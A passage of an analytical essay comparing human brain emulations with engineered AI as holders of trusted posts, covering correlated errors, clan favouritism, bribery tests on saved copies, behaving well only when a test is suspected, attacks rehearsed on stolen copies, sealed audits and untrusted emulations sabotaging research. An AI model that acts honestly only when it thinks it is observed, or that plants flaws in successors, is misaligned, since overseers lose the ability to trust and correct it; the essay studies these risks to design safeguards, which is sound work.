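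Speed also turns a small risk into a large one. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent. The calculation treats the generations as independent. If there are n of them in a year, then

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ = 0.4,

which gives n ≈ 102. At 25 years to a generation, that is about 2,550 years of experience in one calendar year, which fits Hanson's account of emulations living through millennia while a human lives through a year.

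Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken a hope for a promise. The book suggests that emulations might be reluctant to attack humans if both relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and many emulations kept direct social ties to humans. Hanson called this "a reasonable hope" and offered few guarantees, especially about what would follow the age of emulations, which would last a year or two.

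The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the true figure might be far higher or lower. Caplan expects the risk to rise as the two groups grow apart, while Hanson's shared institutions could keep it down. But most of the alarm in the calculation comes from speed, and Binder's estimate of what hardware could manage is about five times human speed. At that rate a generation would take five calendar years. Twenty generations would pass in a century, and the chance of expropriation over the whole century would be

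1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 per cent. It would take about 510 years to reach the 40 per cent that Caplan feared in one. A 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century is still dreadful, but it leaves people time to notice trouble and change the rules.

While emulations remain expensive, there might be only a few dozen in important posts, serving as judges and overseers among billions of humans. That is too few to form a rival nation. They could still do great harm through their offices, but that is a reason to limit the powers of each office, as people do with human officeholders.

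Caplan doubts the condition on which his argument depends. In another post on Econlib, he wrote that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like humans they can find, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson objected in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and challenged Caplan to name any workers who were.

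Even if Caplan is right about ordinary jobs, docile people would be poor originals for emulations in positions of trust. A judge who never disagreed with an employer would simply give the employer's rulings, and an equally docile overseer would approve whatever the developer wanted to release. Choosing people for obedience might reduce the danger of revolt, but it would remove the independence that could make an emulation worth its price. The right original is someone who would refuse an improper order but would not join a conspiracy against the people giving it. Many human officials seem to meet that description, but only in the circumstances they have lived in so far.

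### An honest official as software

Suppose a woman has approved payments at a government ministry for 25 years and has never taken a bribe. She agrees to a scan, and the company that owns the resulting emulation runs a thousand copies at five times human speed, approving payments for its clients. The copies have no contact with her husband or daughter. By Binder's figures, the copies would need 20 million H100-equivalents, half the world's projected stock of AI computing at the end of 2026, so the example assumes much cheaper hardware. It also assumes a perfect scan and correct learning rules, so that any change in the copies comes from how they live.

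Some of her motives depend on having a body, including hunger, tiredness, sexual desire, the avoidance of pain, and much of fear and anxiety, which people feel partly as a racing heart or a tight stomach. The copies would have these feelings only as far as the operator simulated a body that produced them. A tight stomach may be part of what stopped her from signing a doubtful invoice. If the company reduced the copies' anxiety to get more work out of them, it might also weaken their scruples. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, suggests that people looking ahead to a competitive future will fear firms enslaving workers, drugging them into submission or tricking them with ideology. An emulation's owner might be able to produce the same effect as drugs by changing a setting in the simulation.

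Other motives depend on mortality. The official feared death, saved for old age, wanted to leave something to her daughter and hoped that people would remember her well. Salamon suggests that digital minds, being potentially immortal, might take a longer view and fewer risks. That seems plausible for an emulation that controls its own backups. The copies in this example don't control theirs, and the company can pause or delete any of them at any time, so they have more to fear than she did. Fear of deletion might keep them to the rules as long as the company wanted honest work, but it would also push them to approve an improper payment if the company wanted that.

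Shame, gratitude, loyalty and concern for reputation depend on community. When someone offered her money, she could imagine having to explain it to her daughter. The copies have nobody outside the company whose approval could reach them. But they have one another, a thousand people with the same memories and grievance, so they would have an obvious group to be loyal to. Hanson based his hope of peace on direct social ties to humans, and the company has cut those ties.

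Her belief that stealing is wrong, her pride in careful work and her habits would probably last longest, because they don't depend on anyone watching. But ten calendar years at five times human speed would give her fifty years of experience, twice the length of her career, without most of the other supports for her honesty. Most people have never had to stay honest for that long in such conditions.

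The copies would also face different temptations from those the official faced. A cash bribe would fail because the copies cannot own anything, but a client might offer a message from her daughter, or a backup on a computer beyond the company's reach. Nobody ever offered the official anything like that, so her spotless record is weak evidence of how the copies would respond.

Even if the copies kept her motives intact, they could act differently. She was honest with a ministry that paid her and that she was free to leave. A copy with the same conscience might decide it owed no honesty to a company that owned it, as an honest person might feel free to lie to a kidnapper. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation is legally bound to fulfil a contract it had no part in signing. Each copy would remember signing and might feel bound for a time, but she probably didn't think she was agreeing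 to have a thousand copies work for decades without pay.

The company could remove many of these strains by paying the copies, limiting their terms, letting them stop, and slowing them to human speed for calls home. Hanson gives employers a reason to do so in *Caplan on Age of Em*, arguing that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work and are a bad way to get careful thought or initiative. That argument is good when the employer can see the quality of the work. But when an employer cannot tell an honest approval from a corrupt one, bad treatment could make the copies dishonest long before the results showed it. Decent treatment also costs money, and competition among emulations might select for those willing to work without it.

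The example of the thousand copies is deliberately extreme. A single emulated judge who works at human speed, earns a salary and talks to old friends at weekends would live much more like the original person, whose record would be a fair guide to the judge's conduct for at least the first few years. Binder doubts that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. That doubt seems right for the thousand copies but too strong for the judge. An employer who wants to benefit from a person's character has to preserve enough of that person's life to sustain it, which rules out much of what makes software cheap and convenient.

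### The comparison with engineered AI

Mineault and colleagues point out that emulations only have to be safer than the alternative to be the better choice. An altered personality, a badly chosen original or an unhappy life as software would count against emulations, but a principal might still prefer them if engineered AI were likely to have much worse goals.

Salamon and Eth both thought that an engineered AI might lack humanlike motivation. Salamon argued that values differ starkly even among animals, that the range of possible values is much larger, and that designing a powerful AI whose goals left room for humans would be like threading a needle. Eth saw two separate problems for developers: learning how to give an AI any chosen set of values, and describing human values, such as fairness or happiness, in terms the AI could understand.

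Eth wrote in 2017, before large language models, which have learned a great deal about fairness and happiness from human writing without anyone having to define either. Describing human values to an AI therefore looks like a much smaller problem than it did. However, a model could understand what people value, such as honesty, without being committed to it. Researchers can also inspect, test and retrain these models, which Binder thinks makes them better understood than an emulated human would be.

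Whether engineered AI can offer equal assurance therefore depends on how actual systems behave, particularly when they have power and believe nobody is watching, and arguments about the range of possible minds cannot settle the question.

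## Familiar failure modes

An emulation whose motives are no better than an engineered AI's could still be the safer choice if people knew more about how it would go wrong. A company that knows money tempts treasurers can require a second signature on large payments, but it can't prepare this way for a failure nobody has thought of.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People may call an agent predictable because they know its average error rate, as an insurer knows roughly how many drivers will crash next year but not which ones. They may know what kinds of mistakes it makes, and so where to look for them. They may know the limits of what it can do, and therefore of the harm it can cause. Or they may understand its motives well enough to guess how it will respond to a bribe or a threat.

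An agent can be predictable in one of these ways but not in the others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that fails on particular, known tasks can get the same accuracy score as one that fails equally often at random. They prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably, a principle they draw from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

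Engineered AI has the advantage that its average error rate can be measured cheaply. At Binder's central estimate, testing an emulation on 10,000 one-hour practice cases would cost $400 million. An employer could instead look at the record of the person who was emulated, but one career contains too few serious failures to estimate a failure rate.

An emulation's limited capability is less of an advantage than it seems, because an emulated manager would have AI assistants like everyone else and could use them to do whatever they can do. Even at five times human speed, an emulation could not read a million contracts overnight by itself, but it could have its assistants read them.

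There is more reason to expect recognisable mistakes from emulations than from engineered AI. In the IEEE Spectrum article *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, make several mistakes on the same subject, and get worse when tired or distracted. People also often admit when they don't know enough to answer. Language models, they wrote, made mistakes scattered across all subjects and were just as confident when wrong. The contrast has since weakened, as Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates noticeably better. Schneier and Sanders also noted that models have some human-looking weaknesses, such as giving different answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion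 polls.

People constantly judge one another's motives and are often wrong, as Madoff's investors were. But they know which motives to suspect, and they have designed positions of authority with those motives in mind.

### Institutions built around human failings

Schneier and Sanders write that people have become good at correcting human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. They also cite double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts. The usual safeguards on positions of trust are similar, and each assumes something about the person in the post.

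| Safeguard | Human failing | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | greed | auditors can keep up with the work |
| Double signature | greed, carelessness | two signers will seldom make the same mistake or want the same bribe |
| Rotation and rest | fatigue | a rested person works better |
| Recusal | favouritism | a judge has few close ties, and others can find them |
| Term limit | corruption by power | the calendar shows how long someone has held power |
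| Separation of powers | corruption by power | rival offices go to people with different interests |

Because of these safeguards, an agent that errs more often can be easier to govern. Suppose an emulation and an engineered AI each approve 10,000 payments a year. The emulation makes 200 mistakes, mostly duplicate invoices and favours to friends, and auditors who have seen such things for decades catch 99 per cent of them. The AI makes only 10, but they are unlike anything the auditors know, and half get through. A mistake costs $2,000 to put right if the auditors catch it and $500,000 if they don't. The yearly costs are

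Emulation: 198 × $2,000 + 2 × $500,000 = $1,396,000

Engineered AI: 5 × $2,000 + 5 × $500,000 = $2,510,000

The AI makes a twentieth as many errors, but they cost about 80 per cent more in total. These figures are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. The AI would be cheaper if the auditors learned to catch 73 per cent of its mistakes, or if it made five a year instead of ten. The saving of $1.1 million is also trivial compared with the estimated $80 million a year that running an emulation costs at present, although it would cover the $396,000 premium in the earlier example where prices have fallen.

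The illustration shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring missed failures and delays in detection as well as average accuracy.

The most worrying human failing in positions of trust is corruption by power, and the evidence for it is mixed. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of the research, links power to feelings of entitlement and a weaker sense of fairness. It adds that powerful people tend to mix with one another, which makes it easier to trade favours and protect friends. In experiments where leaders decided how to split money with a group, people who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effects of power.

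However, *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. The experiments in *When those who know do share* found little sign that power makes people keep useful information to themselves. If personality matters more than power, choosing carefully whom to emulate would help, because each copy would start with the personality the employer chose.

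Nobody can say how likely a given official is to become corrupt, but people understand corruption well enough to guard against it. A term limit works without that prediction because it removes honest and corrupt officials alike. The same safeguard would work on an emulation if the assumption behind it still held.

### Copies that fail together

Much of the value of a second opinion comes from its being someone else's. Suppose that each judge decides 10 per cent of cases wrongly. If three judges err independently, a majority of them will be wrong in

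3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent of cases, and a panel of a thousand would almost never be wrong.

Copies of one judge start with the same memories and prejudices. Perhaps the original was too ready to believe confident witnesses, and in 8 per cent of cases this makes every copy wrong. In the remaining cases each copy errs independently 2.2 per cent of the time, so that any one copy is still wrong in about 10 per cent of all cases. A majority of three copies will be wrong in

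0.08 + 0.92 × (3 × 0.022² × 0.978 + 0.022³) ≈ 0.081,

or 8.1 per cent. Adding 997 more copies would lower this only to 8 per cent, because all thousand share the blind spot.

Copying judges does more harm to appeals. The trial judge and the appeal judge will both be wrong in 1 per cent of cases if they are independent, but in 8 per cent if the appeal judge is a copy of the trial judge.

The size of the problem depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of any two judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, gives a formula for how much voting reduces error, from which it follows that N judges are worth

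N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.78, so a thousand copies are worth about 1.3 independent judges. Differences in experience would lower the correlation over time, but only on matters where the copies' experience had actually differed.

Engineered AI has this weakness too, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. By the formula above, thirty such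 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Voting among models can add very little. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three graders was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single grader. Models that debated their answers never did better than the strongest of them did alone. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found agreement in trading advice even among models that had no contact with one another.

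People seem to vary more than AI models, at least in some kinds of work. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. If the same is true of legal judgement, a panel of emulations of different people could correct its members' mistakes better than a panel of AI models. But each member would need a separate scan, and an employer who had paid for one scan would be tempted to fill the panel with copies.

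Copying does help in one respect, since *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that a population of copies with identical motives provides a large set of data for predicting what they will do. A thousand copies would accumulate a thousand years of office-holding in one calendar year, enough to reveal failures that would not show up in a single career. The data would not reveal a blind spot that no case had yet tested, and a case that did could mislead all thousand copies at once.

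### Favouritism within a clan

Copies might also favour one another deliberately. Hanson expects ems to trust their clan (all copies of one original) more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. Each clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages as a unit, so its members would have a stake in one another's success. He concludes that favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than family favouritism is now, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it.

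Hanson thinks that favouritism between copies of the same person would particularly undermine experts who give abstract professional advice. A client can see whether a plumber has stopped a leak, but may never learn whether an auditor was too kind to a set of accounts. If the auditor and the accountant were copies of the same person, the client would have good reason to doubt a favourable report. Hanson therefore expects emulations to rely less on such experts. Much of the work that people might pay extra to have an emulation do, such as auditing, judging and approving AI systems, is expert work of this sort.

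Scientific funding has a milder version of the problem. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* describes how reviewers of grant applications know most about work close to their own, but also tend to favour it. Similarly, another copy of an emulation would be the best able to understand its reasoning but the least suitable to inspect it.

The obvious remedy is to extend recusal to the whole clan. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of who was copied from whom, so clan ties would be harder to hide than human friendships, and a rule against one clan providing both signatures where two are required would be simple to enforce. Alliances between clans would be harder to stop, and Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities.

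Rulers have tried more drastic remedies for favouritism. City Ethics' *The Perils of Nepotism* recounts that Chinese emperors gave senior posts to eunuchs, who could not have children to favour, and that Muslim rulers created elite slave troops who were not allowed to marry. The eunuchs and soldiers eventually became powerful interest groups. Emulations appointed because they had no families could also become one, particularly if they depended on one another to avoid being switched off.

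### Attacks on a copied mind

Someone who wants to corrupt a human judge has few chances to succeed, because a judge offended by the first offer may report it to the police. Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone holding an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on the entire clan of copies.

An attacker who had stolen a copy of an emulated judge could run it in a simulated office and make it an offer. If the copy refused, the attacker could reset it and try a different offer, and the copy would remember nothing. Suppose one approach in a thousand would work. The chance of finding at least one that works in 5,000 attempts is

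1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or over 99 per cent. At ten minutes an attempt and $40,000 an hour, the search would cost about $33 million. This is beyond most criminals, who would also need 20,000 specialised chips, but it is affordable for a government or for a company with billions at stake in a lawsuit.

The original judge's clean record would offer little protection, because it shows only that a few clumsy offers failed. Rotating judges wouldn't help either if the replacement were another copy of the same mind. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft and to have many ways of preventing it. He also suggests that ems in strange situations would suspect they were in a simulation and be especially loyal in case it was a test. A real judge might therefore refuse a peculiar offer, but an attacker with a stolen copy could look for an offer that didn't seem peculiar.

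Engineered AI is also open to repeated attack, since anyone can pay to experiment on a commercial model. According to Schneier and Sanders, some of the tricks that work on these models also fool people, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that a request is a joke. An emulation is therefore not clearly worse off than engineered AI, but attackers can rehearse on a copy of it, so it loses an important protection that the original person had.

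### Speed, long careers and isolation

Rules for officials use calendar time. An emulation running at five times human speed would live through twenty years in a four-year term, and an annual audit would have to cover five years of its work. Lawmakers could write term limits in experienced time, but the audits would require faster auditors or more of them. Hanson also sees a political danger, because rulers who can run faster than everyone else would make strong central government easier to sustain.

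Very long careers are harder to plan for, because no human has had one. Life tenure for judges works partly because judges age and die. Hanson thinks minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so after a few centuries of experience ems could no longer compete with younger ones. An em running at five times human speed would gain three centuries of experience in sixty calendar years. An emulated judge might become too rigid to understand new kinds of cases long before anyone noticed, because its colleagues would compare it with how it was a year earlier.

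Age might also improve an emulation's conduct. Hanson expects older ems to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more conscientious. But this trend comes from ordinary human lives, and nobody knows whether it continues in lives several times as long.

An emulation's isolation would hide some of the usual signs of corruption. Investigators notice when an official on a modest salary buys a yacht, and colleagues notice when someone starts drinking or avoiding old friends. An emulation that lived entirely in a company's data centre might give no such signs, since its bribe could be a backup of itself hidden on someone else's computer, where neither group would see it.

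Punishment could also become a weaker deterrent. A spur has little reason to fear prison if its operator will end it as soon as its task is done. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when members of a group of minds are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, the law might have to punish the group or whoever created it. If a whole clan were punished for one member's crime, it would have a reason to watch its members closely, but also to conceal what they did.

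### Whether predictability is easier to engineer

Binder's objection to this whole argument is that engineers can build bounded, predictable thinking into an AI far more easily than they can get it by emulating a brain. *Superintelligence 27* lists two similar replies to the claim that people understand emulations better than engineered AI: designers can make an AI that is easy to understand, and people know less about how a modified emulation would behave than about an unmodified one.

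Binder is clearly right about bounds on what a system can do. A payments program may be unable to send more than $10,000 or pay an account not on an approved list. An employer could put the same limits on the tools an emulated treasurer used, but those limits would work just as well on a program that cost a hundredth as much. When people can describe in advance everything a job should involve, they can limit it this way and have little need to trust whoever does it.

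That takes a great deal of work away from emulations and leaves the jobs that require discretion. A chief executive or a final court of appeal has to deal with situations that nobody described in advance, and limits tight enough to prevent every serious mistake would also prevent the job from being done. For these jobs, engineers must both set limits and find out how the system fails in conditions they have not tested. If nobody thought of the possibility, a $10,000 limit per payment would not stop a program from approving 5,000 fraudulent payments of $9,000 each, a total of $45 million. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests cover a narrow slice of what AI agents do, and that an agent could score well on reliability while pursuing goals its users did not intend.

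People have already been through much of this testing. They have held power through wars, famines and financial panics, and others have recorded what they did with it. Those records cover many situations that no test designer would think to include. They are a good guide to an emulation only if it lives roughly as people do and the copy is accurate, since errors in how it learns could produce failures that no human has had. As with motives, a single emulated judge who lived much like the original would meet both conditions far better than a thousand fast copies would. Binder's objection is close to decisive in the case of the copies.

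People are also quickly building a record of how engineered AI fails, because so many of them use the same few models. But a new model can fail in ways its predecessor did not, which makes part of the old record obsolete.

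## Testing, copying and auditing an emulated mind

Because emulated minds would be software, they could prove their trustworthiness in ways that living people cannot. An employer could offer bribes to copies of an emulated judge before the judge takes office and see whether they accept. Nobody can test a human candidate this way, because a person remembers the first offer and will suspect the second. A thief with a stolen copy could misuse the same method, rehearsing bribes on it until one worked. The case for these methods rests entirely on argument, since no emulation exists to try them on.

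### Trials of a saved mind

Salamon described the basic idea as testing somebody repeatedly, restarting them each time, and then giving them a carefully chosen role. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a fuller version. The operator saves the emulation, makes many copies from that save, and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations while watching what happens in the software. All the copies start with the same motives and loyalties, so their behavior is evidence about any other copy from the same save. The operator then fills the role with a fresh copy, which remembers none of the trials.

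Trials could reliably reveal a yearly risk as small as 0.8 per cent, which no ordinary career is long enough to do. If the office brings one serious temptation a year and a trial can reproduce it, 373 trials are as informative as 373 years in office. An emulation with a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At ten minutes a trial and $40,000 an hour, the trials would cost about $2.5 million, compared with $80 million a year to run the emulation.

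The trials have to differ, because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will normally do the same thing, so 373 identical trials would count as one. The tester has to vary who makes the offer, how large it is and how tired the judge feels, and the result covers only the situations the tester thought to include. Even then, an emulation that would give in to one approach in a thousand has a 69 per cent chance of passing all 373 trials. The employer could run as many trials as the thief, but the thief needs only one success and may try something the employer never thought of.

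Restarting an emulation also allows comparisons that nobody can make with a living person. A tester can run the same afternoon twice, changing only whether the judge expects a colleague to read the ruling. If the rulings differ, the tester has evidence that this expectation affects the judge's decisions, which years of observation might not reveal.

### Behaving well in case it is a test

An emulation would know that people test emulations, so a dishonest one could behave perfectly until it was sure the tests were over. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, compare a mind in this position to a prisoner, who has good reason to obey the prison's rules without sharing its aims.

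Hanson expects ems to be especially loyal in strange situations because they would suspect they were being tested. They would agree in advance that others could sometimes place them in simulations they could not tell from reality. An employer could test an em judge by making a copy at a random moment. The original would carry on working while the copy lived through a simulated version of the same afternoon, and neither would know which it was. If the copy took a bribe, the employer would dismiss the original.

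Let G be what an emulation gains from a real betrayal, P what it loses if the opportunity was a test, and q the probability it gives to being in a test. A purely selfish emulation will stay honest if

qP > (1 − q)G, or q > G ÷ (G + P).

If an emulated mind would lose nine times a bribe's value by being dismissed, a chance of just over 10 per cent that the offer is staged is enough reason to refuse it. Employers can create that much suspicion cheaply when real bribes are rare. A judge who receives one real offer in ten years and one staged offer every year should put the chance that any given offer is staged at 10 in 11. Each staged offer would cost about $6,700.

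Deterrence works much less well when the prize is enormous. An overseer of AI systems with a chance to seize lasting control of a country might value that control at 999 times the penalty, and would then hold back only if it was more than 99.9 per cent sure it was being tested. Suspecting a test could also distort how an honest emulation behaves. If it mistook a real emergency for an exercise, it might keep to the rules when only breaking them would save lives.

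An employer who only wants honest work may not care whether it comes from conscience or from suspicion of being tested, as long as the suspicion lasts. But if the copies refuse bribes because they think someone is testing them, their record is a poor guide to what they would do if they were certain nobody was. To measure motives, a tester has to convince the copy that it is not in a test, whereas an employer who wants deterrence has to keep it unsure. Bradley and Saad note that a developer has reason to do both, persuading an emulation in testing that it is already at work and leaving an emulation at work unsure whether the testing has ended. An emulation that learned of this practice would have grounds to doubt even convincing evidence that it was free.

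### Asking an archived copy

Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of experience, and expects the law to use these archives to establish what someone knew and intended. That assumes very cheap storage. Binder estimates that each emulation would take up about 2 petabytes, so saving one every five minutes through a 2,000-hour working year would fill 48 exabytes (48,000 petabytes). The operator would therefore have to store only the changes or save less often.

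If an emulated manager sold a division at noon for a suspiciously low price, investigators could start the copy saved at 11.55 and ask why it was about to sell. It would not know how the sale turned out, so it could not adjust its reasons to fit, and it would have had no time to prepare a defence. If it was evasive, they could restart it and have a simulated colleague ask instead. The copy could still lie, especially if the manager was already planning a fraud. A confession obtained by restarting a witness until it confessed would be very weak evidence.

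Archives could also help with drift, which an emulation may not notice in itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state approve or veto later changes to a mind after observing their effects. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether institutions could keep the same values for millions of years, proposes that an institution start fresh copies of the original mind whenever it faces a novel or high-stakes decision. The institution would brief the copies in different ways, in case the briefing determined the answer, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. All the copies would then discuss what to do.

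An old copy of an emulated mind can detect that something has changed but may be bad at telling whether the change is for the worse. An emulated judge with twenty years of experience ought to disagree with its first-day copy about some things. *AGI and Lock-in* treats strong disagreement from a less informed version as a warning sign that calls for investigation, which seems about right.

### An audit of a rival firm

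Some work requires seeing private information that the client would prefer nobody to remember. Hanson therefore expects ems to use spurs, which are short-lived copies, for counselling, auditing and police work. A police spur could study private information and report only violations of the law. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar digital mind that inspects private computers with full access, reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection.

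Consider two invented firms. Alder licenses a chip design to its rival Birch for a share of Birch's sales, and suspects Birch of under-reporting them. Birch's accounts would settle the question, but they also list its customers and prices, which Alder would love to see. If Alder's auditor is an emulation, the firms could proceed like this:

1. They agree on one question, whether Birch under-reported last year's sales by more than 2 per cent, and on a neutral company to run the computer.
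2. The neutral company puts a copy of Alder's auditor on a sealed machine, and Birch loads its complete accounts.
3. The copy stays there for exactly 40 hours, however soon it finds the answer, and then gives a yes or a no.
4. The neutral company passes the answer to both firms and erases the copy, the accounts and the working papers.

Alder learns whether Birch under-reported its sales, and has reason to believe the answer because the auditor is its own. It learns nothing else about the accounts except what it can infer from that answer. Birch learns the answer but nothing about Alder, provided Birch does not run the machine. The copy arrives knowing everything the auditor knows about Alder's business. The auditor back at Alder hears the verdict without the reasons, so it could not defend the verdict in court. A finding of under-reporting might therefore be most useful as a trigger for an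 ordinary audit, which Birch could agree to in advance. At Binder's central estimate the 40 hours would cost $1.6 million, so the disputed royalties would have to be large to justify the expense.

If the answer is yes, Birch's finance director may have an innocent explanation that must stay secret, such as a confidential settlement with a customer. If the director is also an emulation, the firms could use what Hanson calls a safe, which lets one em show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". An operator puts a spur, or temporary copy, of both the director and the auditor into an isolated box. The director's copy describes the settlement, and the auditor's copy decides whether it accounts for the missing sales. The operator then erases the box, and the two originals learn only whether the auditor's copy answered yes or no. Hanson explains the procedure and several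 of its weaknesses in *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Other information could still leak. Alder learns that Birch has a secret as soon as Birch proposes the safe, and can guess how much it matters from what Birch is willing to pay. The copies could also reveal something by asking for unusual documents or finishing early. The computer's cache could leak information too, because files that the copies had opened might load faster afterwards. Hanson therefore recommends that every box run for a standard time, have access to a standard wide range of sources that leaves no visible trace, and return only one bit.

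The director's copy could also use the privacy of the box to threaten the auditor. Hanson would add an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the box return "void" on suspecting a threat. The box then has three possible answers, so it can release up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of one. Repeated use matters more than this small increase, because twenty yes-or-no boxes could together pick out one possibility in 2²⁰, or about a million, more than enough to identify a customer.

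Limiting the output to one bit also doesn't guarantee that the bit answers the right question. Before the copying, the auditor could decide that a yes will mean Birch is close to bankruptcy. Its copy would remember the plan, and Alder would receive a valuable secret instead of the answer it had asked for. Even an honest yes shows only that the director's copy was persuasive, and a week of checking might reveal problems that the auditor's copy missed during an hour in a sealed box.

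Running the director, the auditor and the judge for an hour would cost $120,000. Hanson suggests letting people bet on each box's output and running only a small percentage of the boxes. If firms ran one box in twenty, the average computing cost would fall to $6,000 a dispute.

Hanson also expects rulers to use safes to reassure wary citizens. A politician could let copies of a jury of voters watch months of the politician's private activity and report only whether they were satisfied, though the voters would have to be emulations too. But safes could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. As *Bits Of Secrets* notes, people could act on knowledge they don't have in their own minds. A corrupt manager could send a copy to hear an illegal proposal, sign after the copy answers yes, and truthfully tell investigators that it doesn't know why it signed. The manager's archived copies wouldn't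 know either. Employers who relied on archives would probably have to forbid managers from using safes without permission.

### Whoever runs the hardware

All these methods depend on the honesty of the person running the computer. A dishonest operator could test one saved mind and install another, edit a copy after its last test and before it starts work, or change its answer from no to yes before it leaves the computer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, manipulate or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it.

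There are some partial defences. An employer could compare cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from the saved files, to check that the mind taking office is the one that passed the tests. The fingerprints would not reveal what the operator did to the mind afterwards. For treaties between states that distrust each other, Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with emulations from each side. A program whose code anyone can read would protect them from tampering. All the members could check the incoming data, and each would have its own way to alert the outside world. Their messages would be short and public, which leaves little room for hidden messages, and regularly resetting the emulations to saved states would stop them from taking military secrets home. Similar teams could supervise trials and safes.

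Publishing the code is of limited help. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two parties who build a treaty enforcer together can't rely on it if one can't spot vulnerabilities the other has planted. They suggest having the less expert party design it and the more expert party inspect it. But nobody designs an emulated brain, and experts could read every line of the program that runs it and still miss a hidden loyalty among the brain's 170 trillion synapses.

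### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to the saved version of a mind, but the emulation starts changing as soon as it begins work. Shulman would deal with this by restarting emulations frequently, but Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on brief copies of one mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks that detecting when values diverge could be expensive, and that bringing human minds closer to perfect team loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

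An employer could instead let the emulation keep learning and run the trials on a new copy every year, for $2.5 million each time. Annual tests might catch a slow decline, but they would miss a grievance that began the week after a test. For work that requires long experience, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervision and frequent retesting by systems that have less context and have had less opportunity to drift. These supervisors could not judge every decision, but they might prevent a catastrophic one. An emulated chief executive would then answer to supervisors who knew the business less well than it did, much as human chief executives answer to their boards.

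### Using untrustworthy emulations to make better ones

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, imagines that the first productive emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered to improve their performance, rather than faithful copies of well-chosen people. A business or state that waited for more trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage, and a longer wait would make it more likely that someone deployed the untrustworthy ones. Shulman asks whether these emulations could shorten the wait by doing the research needed to make better ones.

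With a hundred times the hardware, trustworthy emulations could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster. Untrusted emulations would need humans to check their work and prevent escape or sabotage, and human supervisors cannot speed up. As an illustration, suppose that supervision takes 5 per cent of the time that a human team would have needed for the whole project. The project would then run

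1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 100) ≈ 17

times faster than the human team, instead of a hundred. Shulman argues that the gain could still be large. At the fivefold speed that Binder considers feasible, the same amount of supervision would cut the gain only from 5 to about 4.2.

Whether emulations can safely do research on emulation depends on what their supervisors can check. Supervisors could compare a proposed rule of synaptic learning with recordings from living neurons, which the emulations could not falsify without access to the laboratory. A subtle flaw in the software for the next generation would be harder to find, and an emulation that wanted its successors to share its goals would have a motive to plant one. A developer today would more likely give this research to engineered AI, and would also have to worry about sabotage.

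### The moral cost

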